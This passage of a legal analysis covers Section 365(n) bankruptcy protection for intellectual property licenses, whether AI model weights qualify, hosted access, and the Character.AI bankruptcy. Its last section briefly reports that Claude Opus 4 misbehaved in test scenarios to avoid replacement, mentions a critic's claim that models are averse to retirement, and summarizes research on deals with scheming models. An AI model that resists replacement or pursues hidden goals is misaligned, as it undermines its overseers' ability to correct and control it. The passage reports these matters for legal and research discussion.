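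The Fourth Circuit affirmed in *Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company* (Niemeyer, 2013). Jaffé argued that Section 1522(a) only guarantees creditors fair access to the foreign case and does not let a US court protect them from foreign law. Niemeyer called this "not illogical", but concluded that protecting both the debtor and its creditors requires weighing their interests against each other, since they often conflict. The guide to the UN model law also called for a balance. He reviewed Mitchell's decision only for reasonableness and upheld it.

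The US government had asked the court to reverse because it thought Mitchell was using American law to control a German proceeding. Niemeyer replied that Mitchell had only put a condition on Jaffé's power over American patents. That description is fair, but the condition still reduced what creditors in Germany would receive. Any country that protects local licensees this way makes it harder for one court to treat all of a bankrupt company's creditors alike.

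The same court had decided *Lubrizol*. Niemeyer now quoted the Senate report's complaint about the burden on American technology, written with *Lubrizol* in mind. Judge Wynn declined to join that part of the opinion, calling it "unnecessary dictum". The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Supreme Court Declines Review Fourth Circuit Decision Jaffe v Samsung* reports.

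Mitchell had also held that canceling the licenses would be "manifestly contrary" to US public policy, a separate ground for refusing help under Section 1506. The Fourth Circuit did not rule on that ground. If it had, licensees might have had a nearly automatic right to Section 365(n) in Chapter 15 cases. Instead, a licensee must win a balancing test, and WilmerHale's *In re Qimonda AG* notes that later courts may confine the decision to its facts. Samsung and Intel could pay for economists and four days of testimony, but a small software customer might have trouble proving its losses or showing that a whole industry depends on its kind of license.

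The ruling also left the licenses under Qimonda's other 6,000 or so patents to foreign law. A company that sells chips worldwide could keep its American rights and still face infringement suits in Germany.

Foreign administrators can also seek free-and-clear sales. The court in *In re Giftcraft Ltd*, a Chapter 15 case, approved such a sale, including assets in the United States, after KPMG requested it as foreign representative and nobody objected. A licensee whose licensor is abroad therefore needs to watch both the foreign case and any Chapter 15 case, and to raise Section 365(n) in the American court before it approves a sale.

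### Licenses the trustee can undo

Section 365(n) also does not save a license that the trustee can cancel under the avoiding powers in Sections 544 to 549. Rovner cited two bankruptcy rulings that Section 365's protections for tenants and buyers of land likewise do not limit Section 544(a), which lets a trustee defeat certain unrecorded interests. Mondaq's *Reconciling Section 365(h) of the Bankruptcy Code with Sections 363(f) and 544(a)* describes trustees using Section 544(a), as well as sales, to attack leases. For licensees, the main danger from the avoiding powers is failing to record an exclusive copyright license.

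The trustee can also challenge a license as a preference or as a transfer for too little, the two grounds that Westbrook considered for Lubrizol's license. Section 547 covers preferences made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or in the year before it if the licensee is an insider, such as a director or a company under common control. Section 548 covers transfers made for too little in the two years before the filing, and Section 544(b) lets the trustee use state law, which often allows four years.

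Suppose that eight months before filing for bankruptcy, the software developer is insolvent and grants its founder's new company a perpetual, exclusive license for $50,000. A fair price would have been $2 million. The trustee can ask the court to undo the license, and the founder's company cannot prevent this by electing to keep its rights under Section 365(n). If the company acted in good faith, it can get credit for the $50,000 it paid, but a founder who knew the software's value would struggle to show good faith.

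The trucking company faces much less risk if it paid a market price for its license while the developer was financially healthy. A licensee that deals with a company in financial trouble should pay with new money instead of canceling debt the company owes it, and keep evidence that the price was fair, such as competing quotes or an independent valuation.

Section 549 covers licenses the debtor grants after filing. A software company in Chapter 11 can keep selling ordinary licenses to customers, but it needs court approval for a deal outside its usual business, such as an exclusive license to its main product. If it signs such a deal without approval, the trustee can undo it.

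## Whether model weights count as intellectual property

Section 365(n) protects a licensee only if its license covers "intellectual property" as the Bankruptcy Code defines it, and no court has decided whether an AI model's weights fit that definition. The law firm Baker Donelson says a license to weights held as trade secrets "likely qualifies". Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, is more guarded and sees no reason for bankruptcy courts to define intellectual property more broadly than other federal courts do. On that view, weights not protected by ordinary trade secret, copyright or patent law would fall outside the definition.

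Bankruptcy judges have had little chance to consider the question. The parent of Builder.ai, which claimed to build apps with AI, filed under Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025, but the case mostly concerned allegations of fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that questioned whether programmers had been doing the work attributed to the AI. Both law firms conclude that the case did little to settle how courts will treat AI assets.

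If weights fall outside the definition, the licensee can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2019 rule on rejection, but it can't use Section 365(n) to make the trustee hand over a file that the licensor promised and never delivered.

### Weights, code and outputs

Suppose the trucking company's software developer adds a model that predicts how long a delivery run will take. A simple model would multiply the distance in miles by one number, multiply the number of stops by another, and add the results. The developer starts with guesses for the two numbers. A training program compares the model's predictions with thousands of past runs and adjusts the numbers until the errors stop shrinking. If the final numbers are 2 and 5, the model predicts 45 minutes for a run of 10 miles with 5 stops.

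The 2 and the 5 are the weights, the program that multiplies and adds is the code, and the 45 minutes is the output. A California statute on advanced AI, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

Large models have billions of weights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* (2024) describes a finished model as two files, a simple one with the code that sets out how the model works and a much larger one that holds the weights. The code is of little use without the weights. Engineers can often rewrite the code or get similar code for free, but replacing the weights is much harder because it means training the model again.

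### The trade secret test

The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property begins with trade secrets, the category that best fits weights a company keeps private. The Code doesn't define "trade secret", but Congress defined it elsewhere in federal law in 1996 and later gave owners a right to sue under that definition. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers all types of technical and business information, including formulas, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. A bankruptcy court could also apply state law, which in most states uses a similar test.

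A file of numbers is clearly information of this kind. It doesn't matter that a computer produced the numbers, because the test does not require an author. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* divides the rest of the test into three parts: the information must actually be secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

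Weights that have never left the developer's servers are easily secret enough for trade-secret protection. They can remain so after the developer gives copies to customers, if every customer agrees to keep them confidential. The law also requires that competitors cannot readily work out the information by lawful means, and ordinary use of a model does not reveal its billions of weights.

Value is usually easy to show for a leading model. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports an estimate that ChatGPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, and a competitor with the weights could avoid most of that cost. Value is harder to show for an old model. If a free model predicts delivery times just as well, competitors gain little from seeing the developer's weights, however much the developer spent on them. Potential value also counts under the statute,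 which helps with an unfinished model but not much with an obsolete one.

Reasonable measures for weights might include encryption, limits on who can copy the file, records of each access, and confidentiality agreements with employees and customers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes Anthropic's warning that foreign states, insiders or people hired under false identities might obtain its proprietary data, including information about its models. Protective measures don't have to be perfect, so a company can disclose such risks and still have taken reasonable precautions.

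In a bankruptcy, the licensee may have to prove that the weights are trade secrets, although the licensor holds the evidence about security. According to JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, the Seventh Circuit recently affirmed the dismissal of a claim over customer lists and prices because the plaintiff had not shown that the information qualified as a trade secret. EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, says courts want to know exactly which part of an AI system is secret. The trucking company's license should therefore identify the weights by version, state that they are trade secrets, and require the developer to describe its security measures every year. A statement in a contract can't make public information secret, but it makes it harder for the developer to deny later that it treated the weights as secret.

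A trustee may also be reluctant to argue that the developer never protected its weights properly, even if that argument might defeat the trucking company's election. The trustee probably wants to sell the same weights, and a buyer will pay much less for them if the seller has just told a court that they are not a trade secret.

### How weights lose their protection

Some developers give up secrecy by releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that these models often come with custom terms on commercial use and redistribution, unlike most open-source software, which uses standard licenses that grant broad rights. Restrictive terms don't make the weights secret again, so an open-weight license can't qualify as a trade-secret license. A developer that releases last year's model can still keep this year's weights secret, because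 they are different numbers.

One stolen copy doesn't end the owner's trade-secret rights, because under the federal statute someone who uses the secret knowing that it came from a thief is also liable. But if the leaked file spreads until competitors generally have it, it is no longer a secret. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

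A company running out of money may also fail the test without any leak. Baker Donelson points out that distressed companies have often cut spending on security and staff, which makes it harder to show reasonable measures. The developer might lay off the engineer who controls access to the weights, forget to cancel former employees' passwords, and move the file to cheaper storage that more people can open. A court would probably excuse a small company for lacking a large company's defenses, but not for letting anyone with an old password open the file.

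The outcome could depend on when the weights stop being a trade secret. Suppose the developer files for bankruptcy in March while the weights are still secret, the weights leak in June, and the developer rejects the license in September. The trucking company can argue that Section 365(n) preserves its rights as they existed just before the filing, when the license covered a trade secret. The trustee can answer that by September no law protected the weights. The trucking company has the better argument, because otherwise a trustee could weaken a licensee's rights by neglecting the estate's property. Still, a licensee that needs a copy of the weights should ask for it as soon as the licensor files.

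### Copying what a model does

A competitor can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model behaves much like the original but has different weights. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly this way. The additional computing used to train R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, according to Beck Reed Riden.

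Courts have not explicitly decided whether this violates trade secret law, and Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, treats the question as open in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The federal statute allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids misrepresentation and breaches of a duty of secrecy. A competitor that opened accounts under false names would therefore face more legal risk than an ordinary customer.

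The licensee's position under Section 365(n) doesn't depend on whether distillation is lawful. Even if it is, the original weights can remain secret, because the competitor has only learned to approximate their results. Distillation would hurt the licensee's case mainly if good imitations became so cheap and common that secrecy lost value. Techniques that recover a model's actual weights would be a more direct threat. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* warns that competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering opaque systems. If they could recover the weights easily and lawfully, the weights would no longer meet the trade-secret test.

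### Whether weights have an author

The definition also covers copyright, which would be a more secure basis for Section 365(n) protection than trade secrecy because it survives publication. A licensee could then qualify even if the weights had leaked or the developer had released them openly.

The code that runs a model can qualify as intellectual property fairly easily if people wrote it. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* says that copyright protects only the code of neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI. A license that covers both code and weights may therefore qualify in part. Even if a court decided that the weights had no protection, the trucking company could keep using the developer's program under Section 365(n), but the program can't predict delivery times without the weights.

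The leading American case on AI and authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a copyright in an image that his "Creativity Machine" had produced, listing the machine as the only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the refusal because a work's initial author must be human. The law firm Bilzin Sumberg (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2026, which left the ruling in place.

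*Thaler* doesn't settle the status of weights. The image in that case was an output, whereas weights exist before the model produces anything, and a developer would name its engineers as the authors, not a machine. The D.C. Circuit accepted that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI's help, but did not decide how much of the work they must do themselves. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* explains that the court also left open whether someone who makes an AI system and uses it to generate a work can be its author.

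Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably have no copyright, mainly because engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process chooses the numbers. They compare this with the Copyright Office's view that a user's prompt to a model is like instructions to a commissioned artist, which describe what the customer wants but leave the artist to decide how to do it. An engineer who chooses training data arguably has no more control over the resulting weights than a user who writes a prompt has over the output.

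Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. Copyright does not protect a procedure or a method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns questions into answers. The best reply is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is only a compiler's translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

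This is persuasive for a model trained on billions of web pages, but less so for a small model whose makers chose every example by hand. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors of the weights. The small model's makers might own a copyright in their selection of examples. They would still have to show that the weights contain that selection in a recognizable form, and a model usually doesn't store its examples as a list.

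The U.S. Copyright Office's recent reports mainly address related questions. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* covers outputs, while Part 3, on training, considers whether weights can infringe other people's copyrights. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's test, which is whether the model "has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression" from the works used to train it. Courts have differed on this. In 2023 a federal court in California called the claim that models were infringing derivative works "nonsensical", but a 2024 ruling from the same district let a claim proceed on evidence that protected material remained inside a model.

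If a model has memorized a novel, the novelist may have rights in the file of weights, but the memorization doesn't give the developer a copyright in the file. It also leaves the licensee worse off, because Section 365(n) restrains the trustee but not the novelist, who can still sue for infringement.

Meta sent takedown notices on the assumption that it owned a copyright in Llama's weights, but the notices led to no ruling on whether it did. Until a court decides, a licensee shouldn't rely on copyright alone.

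### Patents and the remaining categories

A developer may hold a patent on a new way of training or running a model, and a license under that patent qualifies for Section 365(n) like any other. A patent on a particular set of weights is much less likely. Mondaq's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* lists the rule against patenting abstract ideas among the obstacles to protecting AI inventions, and a claim to a bare list of numbers could easily be rejected under that rule. The developer would have little reason to apply anyway. The Patent Office usually publishes an application within 18 months, which would make any weights in it public, and retraining the model would produce different numbers that the patent might not cover.

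A patent on a method could still help a licensee get the weights. The trustee must hand over any embodiment of the licensed intellectual property that the license promised, and a trained model that carries out a patented method is arguably an embodiment of the invention, much as a prototype is. If the license promised the weights, the licensee could then claim them without proving that they were a trade secret. No court has considered this argument.

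A pending patent application also counts, but it covers only the invention it describes, not everything the developer built with that invention. Plant varieties are irrelevant, and so are mask works, which don't include the numbers stored on a chip.

### What the Senate draft would have changed

The confidential research category that Congress dropped from the Senate committee's draft would have let a licensee argue that model weights were the confidential product of research, without proving that they met every part of the trade secret test.

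The omission probably matters less now than it did in 1988. The *Restatement*'s requirement of business use might have excluded an unused experimental model, but the federal definition doesn't require use and allows the value to be potential. The draft would have helped most where a company kept its weights confidential but the licensee couldn't prove their commercial value or the details of the company's security. It would not have helped with weights that were already public.

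The draft might also have covered more of what a licensee needs to maintain a model. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* argues that a failed AI company's most valuable assets may include its engineers' technical discussions, its labeled data, and the human feedback it collected from evaluating models. Together, these materials resemble confidential research. Under the Act, a licensee that was promised such records must show that they are trade secrets, and a trustee could argue that many old messages between engineers have no value to a competitor.

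### Weights built on someone else's work

Many companies build a model by fine-tuning another company's base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the developer licenses a general model from a large AI company and fine-tunes it on delivery records bought from a data broker. The developer's right to license the fine-tuned model to the trucking company then depends on its contracts with both the AI company and the data broker.

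Fine-tuned weights can be a trade secret even if the base model is public, because competitors don't know what the fine-tuning changed. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a separate, much smaller file, in which case the secret may be only that file. The federal trade secret statute also counts a licensee of a trade secret as an "owner", so it can protect a developer who doesn't have title to the base model. Section 365(n) likewise requires the debtor to be a licensor of the intellectual property but not its owner.

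But neither statute expands what the developer can grant. Chafetz and colleagues cite a 2001 Delaware ruling, *In re Golden Books*, for the principle that derivative works remain subject to restrictions on the original. If the base model's license forbids sublicensing, the trucking company can't gain a valid right to the base model by choosing to keep its license. Some licenses are more generous. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta's Llama 3 license gives users ownership of their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the underlying material. But the modified model still contains Meta's work, so users need Meta's permission to redistribute it.

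Data licenses raise a similar problem. Chafetz and colleagues note that some of these licenses restrict the commercial use of anything a company develops with the data, and that courts have not yet directly addressed how such terms apply to AI training. The broker could argue that the weights are a product of its delivery records, and the developer could answer that the weights contain no records, only numbers that the records influenced. The wording of the license will probably matter more than either argument. "Materials developed using the data" would seem to include weights, while "copies of the data" would not, unless the model had memorized some records.

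The developer's bankruptcy can also endanger its own license to the base model. Section 365(c)(1) prevents a debtor from transferring certain contracts without the other side's consent, and courts have applied it to nonexclusive patent and copyright licenses. Morgan Lewis reports that the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits don't let the debtor even assume (keep) such a license without consent, even if it plans no transfer. The First and Fifth Circuits apply the bar only if the debtor intends a transfer. In Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, the base model's owner could therefore refuse consent and prevent the developer from assuming the license its product depends on.

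If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, the base model's owner may find it harder to invoke this rule, because it applies only if another law excuses the owner from dealing with a new party. The owner could still rely on patents, copyright in the accompanying code, or trade secret law. The trucking company would do better to avoid the dispute by getting the owner to agree in writing, before the developer is in financial trouble, that the sublicense will continue even if the developer's own license ends.

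## Licensed copies, hosted access and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Even if model weights count as intellectual property, Section 365(n) protects a customer only if its contract licenses a right to them. Many customers of AI companies never receive the weights. With hosted access, a customer sends questions over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back answers. According to Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026), bankruptcies among AI vendors are inevitable, and bankruptcy law and practice have not fully adapted to the technology.

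For the trucking company, the outcome depends on who runs the delivery-time model and what the contract lets the company do with the weights.

### A copy the licensee runs itself

If the developer gives the trucking company a file of weights and the right to copy, run and modify it on the company's own servers, that is plainly a license, because without permission the company would be misusing a trade secret and perhaps infringing a copyright or patent. If the trustee rejects the contract and the company elects to keep its rights, it can keep using the version that existed when the developer filed for bankruptcy, as long as it pays the royalties.

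Dispatchers would notice no difference the next day, because the model runs without the developer's help. But a model trained on last year's deliveries becomes less accurate as roads and customers change, and the developer will not retrain it. The company can retrain it if it has engineers and the license allows modification. If the license only allows running the weights, the company can keep using the model after the election but cannot update it.

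A copy on the company's own servers can still depend on the developer, because some programs stop working unless the developer's server renews a digital key every month. If the trustee shuts that server down, the company can argue that this interferes with its right to use the model, which Section 365(n) forbids. The trustee will answer that running a server is an active duty and costs money. The company can avoid the dispute by insisting on a permanent key when it signs the license.

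### A dedicated copy in the cloud

Large models need expensive hardware, so many companies rent it from a cloud provider. If the trucking company rents the machines in its own name and loads the weights onto them, it is in nearly the same position as if the machines were in its own building, because the cloud provider isn't bankrupt and the company pays it directly.

The trucking company is more exposed if the developer rents the machines and keeps a separate copy of the model on them for the company. That copy doesn't prove the company has a license. The contract may let the company copy and run the weights, with hosting as an additional service. Or it may promise only that no other customer will use the same machines, in which case the company has bought a better grade of hosted access.

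If there is a license, the election preserves the trucking company's right to use the weights but doesn't require the developer to keep hosting them. The developer may then stop paying the cloud provider, which will shut down the machines. The provider will probably refuse to release the weights to anyone but the developer, its customer. Unless the trucking company has a contractual right to get the weights from the provider, it would have to ask the trustee for them, and the trustee can refuse if no agreement promised the company a copy.

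The company can prepare for this by signing an agreement with the developer and the cloud provider that lets it take over the cloud account if the developer stops supporting the model. It could then restart the model as soon as it started paying the bill.

### Why hosted access is weak

With ordinary hosted access, the trucking company shares the model with the developer's other customers and pays for the predictions. Baker Donelson warns that a license framed around "access services" may not qualify for Section 365(n). Chafetz and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which the customer is bankrupt. They write that a business using another company's model over the internet does not possess or control the model and has only a limited license to access its capabilities.

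The word "license" in such a contract may mean very little, because the customer may be doing nothing that the owner could otherwise prevent. The trucking company doesn't copy the weights, because the developer's computers do that, and it never learns the trade secret. It also doesn't need the owner's permission to receive an estimate that a run will take 45 minutes. It has mainly bought the developer's promise to run the model on request.

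A promise of hosted access requires the licensor to keep providing a service, so it ends with rejection. The Supreme Court's 2019 rule doesn't help the customer much either. In the Court's example, a law firm keeps the photocopier when the dealer stops servicing it. A hosted customer is more like someone who uses a copy shop and has no right to the machine. If the shop closes, the customer keeps the copies it has already made and can claim a refund for any it paid for in advance.

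The customer can't use Section 365(n) to demand the weights instead, because the trustee doesn't have to deliver something the contract didn't include. This limit is fair to creditors because a copy of the weights is worth much more than the service the trucking company bought. With a copy, the company could make unlimited predictions without the developer.

Continued hosting would also be expensive for the estate, which would have to pay for computers and staff. CNA reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company, told the bankruptcy court it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed.

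Electing to keep the contract could even leave a hosted customer worse off. Suppose the trucking company pays a flat $50,000 a month for access. A trustee could argue that part of this fee is a royalty, which the company must pay in full after an election even though the servers are off. A customer that pays per prediction faces less risk because it owes nothing when it makes no predictions. If the contract covers only access, the customer is usually better off treating it as ended, claiming damages and finding another supplier. Baker Donelson advises customers to negotiate a right to get their data back, which would let the trucking company test a replacement on its own past deliveries.

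### Services that include a license

Some service contracts contain real licenses. Morgan Lewis describes "hybrid arrangements" that combine intellectual property rights with hosted services, access to data and duties about how a model is governed. Section 365(n) does not require the license to be the main part of the deal, so a court should read the whole contract, whatever its title.

The trucking company might have a copyright license to a program on its dispatchers' computers that sends questions to the model. It might also need a patent license, because a customer can infringe a patent on a computer system by using the system, even if someone else owns the machines. Section 365(n) could preserve either license but would not keep the servers running, so the dispatchers' program would have nothing to connect to. The patent license might be more useful, since the company could hire someone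 to build a similar service without being sued under that patent.

Fine-tuning can give a hosted customer a more valuable right. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on the trucking company's records, stores the changes in a separate file, and grants the company a license to that file with a right to a copy. The file works only with the base model. If the base model is open-weight, the company can download it and run it with the file on its own, but it cannot use the file if the base model is available only from the bankrupt developer.

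The best contract for a hosted customer would also license the main weights from the start and promise a copy if hosting fails. The customer could then use Section 365(n) even if it had no copy when the developer filed for bankruptcy. A promise to grant a license after a failure would be riskier, as Logitech found in *Storm*. Few customers of a large provider will have enough bargaining power to get either promise.

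### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its app, Character.AI, lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company had more than 20 million monthly users but faced lawsuits over harm to children. Google already had a license to the company's technology and Disney was trying to buy one, but the app's users had only hosted access.

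Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) and Clubic's coverage of the case mention no filing that invokes Section 365(n), although the court's docket may contain one. They also mention no attempt to reject Google's license, which may be why the statute has not come up.

### Google's license from 2024

In August 2024 Google obtained a nonexclusive license to Character.AI's large language model technology, according to Potter Anderson (2024), the law firm that advised Google on Delaware law. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of their researchers. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) puts the licensing deal at $2.7 billion. Potter Anderson's announcement does not disclose how long the license lasts, how Google was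 to pay or whether Google received any model weights.

If Google has paid in full, the license may not be executory. The case is in Delaware, so the judge must follow the Third Circuit's decision in *Exide*, which held that a license was not executory because the licensee had so little left to do. Google might have little left to do beyond keeping the technology secret and respecting limits on its use. On these assumptions, the judge would probably find that Google had done nearly everything it promised, so Character.AI could not reject the license.

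However, a court could treat Google's duty of secrecy as material, because secrecy matters more to an AI company than quality standards did to Exide. Character.AI also has a duty not to sue Google under its patents. The Ninth Circuit counted that kind of duty in *CFLC*, but its decision does not bind a Delaware judge.

Like the hospital chain with its fully paid scheduling program, Google should be able to keep using the technology whichever view prevails. An executory license would help Google mainly if Character.AI had promised it a file and never delivered it. If Google were still paying in installments, it would have to pay the rest in full.

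Google probably loses nothing from the statute's cutoff for improvements. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reported that the license covered Character.AI's "current" technology, which suggests that Google had no right to models the company built after August 2024.

A sale may be a greater danger to Google than rejection. Exame reports that the app's sale contract, as filed in November, included AI models and their weights. If Google's license covers any of the older models in that package, Google should make sure the sale order names the license, in case the judge approves a sale free and clear of other parties' interests.

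### Disney's license

Since Google's license was nonexclusive, Character.AI could offer its technology to Disney too. Clubic reports that Disney would pay $20 million for a perpetual, worldwide, nonexclusive license to use, copy and modify certain technology and patents, and that it has already paid $7.5 million of that. The license excludes the finished conversational models, the training data, users' data, the consumer apps and the brand. It covers some of the company's safety systems, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*.

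Disney would therefore get tools for building chatbots but not the models that Character.AI's users talk to. The license excludes "finished" models, so it might still cover weights from earlier stages of training. But Disney could not use Section 365(n) to obtain the finished models, because the election preserves only what the license grants.

The timing of the license also matters because Section 365(n) applies when a trustee rejects a contract that the debtor made before bankruptcy. If the judge approves Disney's deal, the estate will grant the license during the case, and a later trustee in the same case ordinarily could not reject it as a pre-bankruptcy contract. If the judge refuses, Disney's position depends on what it received when it agreed to the deal before the filing. If it received only a promise of a license after court approval, *Storm* suggests that Section 365(n) would preserve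 nothing, and Disney might have to seek the return of its $7.5 million as a creditor.

Mathur reports in *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* that Disney insisted on completing the deal through bankruptcy, citing Character.AI's shrinking cash and growing legal risks. This was sensible because, if Disney had bought the license privately from a failing company, a trustee could later have argued that $20 million was too little and asked the court to undo the transfer. A public sale makes that argument much harder because other companies have a chance to offer more. To beat Disney, a rival had to bid at least $21.7 million, which covered Disney's price, a $700,000 break-up fee for Disney and another $1 million.

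The state attorneys general question how open the sale was. They told the court that Disney had locked down the deal before the bankruptcy began, according to *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026). On September 18 Disney had agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 employees, including the chief executive, and Clubic reports that the vast majority accepted. A winning rival could offer jobs to 80 percent of them, but it would have to persuade them to leave Disney. The objection has some force, because technology like this is worth much less to a buyer without the people who built it. The attorneys general also complained that Disney would get the technology and staff while Character.AI's legal responsibilities stayed with the bankrupt company.

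Section 365(n) would not have preserved Character.AI's technical support for Google or Disney, but both licensees had hired people who knew how to maintain the technology. Disney is lending former Character.AI employees back to the company to help run its app, under a separate contract that lasts up to five months.

Disney might need Section 365(n) if a later owner of the technology went bankrupt. Suppose the license closes, Disney pays the rest of the price, and a company that has bought the patents files for bankruptcy in Delaware in 2030. Disney's license would predate that bankruptcy. Like Google, Disney could probably keep using the technology whether or not the court found its license executory. A bankruptcy in the first few months would be less predictable, because a judge who treated the license and the staffing contract as one deal might find that Disney still had important obligations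 to perform.

### The sale of the app

On December 2, 2026, Character.AI announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. Smirks and Pangs had opened the bidding at $10 million. CNA reports that other benefits bring the value of the final bid to $32 million.

Most of the objections to this sale concern users' conversations. Baker Donelson explains that under Section 363(b)(1), a company generally can't sell personal information in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed for bankruptcy. The court can allow such a sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing, if no one shows that the sale would violate other law. Bot Mutiny reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the original terms because the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor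 requests to delete data. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

Character.AI has since agreed to exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale. It also argues that it is not selling information to a data broker, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running and users need their accounts to continue, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The exclusion answers the complaint about children's chats, but adults still depend on how the new owner handles theirs.

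As of December 5, both sales still needed Judge Brendan Shannon's approval. He was due to consider them on December 7, but Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general and the court's privacy watchdog asked on December 3 for a seven-day delay.

The app's users have no comparable way to protect their access to the models. Character.AI said when it filed that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Users could not then have elected to keep their characters running, because an ordinary account gives no right to a copy of the weights. If the sale goes through, the characters will survive because Smirks and Pangs wants to run the business. Section 365(n) would not stop the company from immediately replacing the models behind them.

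## Using a license to keep a promise about a model's weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised to store the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because researchers still want to study old models and some users prefer them. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had also misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other way to object. Anthropic also thinks models may have preferences that matter morally.

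Anthropic has since changed the promise in the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have. It now makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and says it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of current and retired models, still referred to the commitment in December 2026.

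The promise covers storing a model's weights but not keeping the model available for use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets paying subscribers talk to it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise continued access to every model because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Some critics consider storage inadequate. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to retiring models from service at all and argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement.

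### A promise that nobody can enforce

If a developer makes a similar promise in a public announcement and then files for bankruptcy, Section 365(n) doesn't protect the promise, because the section protects licensees and the announcement doesn't make anyone a licensee. The announcement may not even be a contract, in which case the trustee has nothing to reject and can stop storing the weights.

A signed contract without a license would add little. If the developer had promised a museum that it would store the weights or keep the model running, that active duty would end with rejection. The museum would have an unsecured claim but would struggle to show that it had lost money. Rewording the promise as "we will not delete the weights" would make the duty passive, but the museum still could not get a court to enforce it after rejection. Even a licensee can then enforce only an exclusivity provision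 by court order, and deletion would not interfere with the museum's right to use the weights, because without a license it has no such right.

A trustee is unlikely to delete a valuable model that it could sell. A preservation promise matters most for old models that no buyer wants, because they are the most at risk. Their files can disappear once the developer stops paying its storage bill, even if the trustee never decides to delete them.

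Another problem with a promise that lasts for the company's lifetime is that it ends if the company sells its assets and closes, and the buyer has made no such promise. A company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 still exists and may keep its promise.

### Deals with AI systems

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers make promises to the models themselves. A schemer is a model that secretly works toward goals its developer did not intend. The developer would offer it compensation for revealing its misalignment or helping to make later models safe. The researchers see credibility as the main obstacle, since the model may doubt that it will be paid.

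An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't sign a contract, sue, or be the licensee of its own weights. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, four states, including Tennessee, have passed bills denying AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed another such bill by 94 votes to 2.

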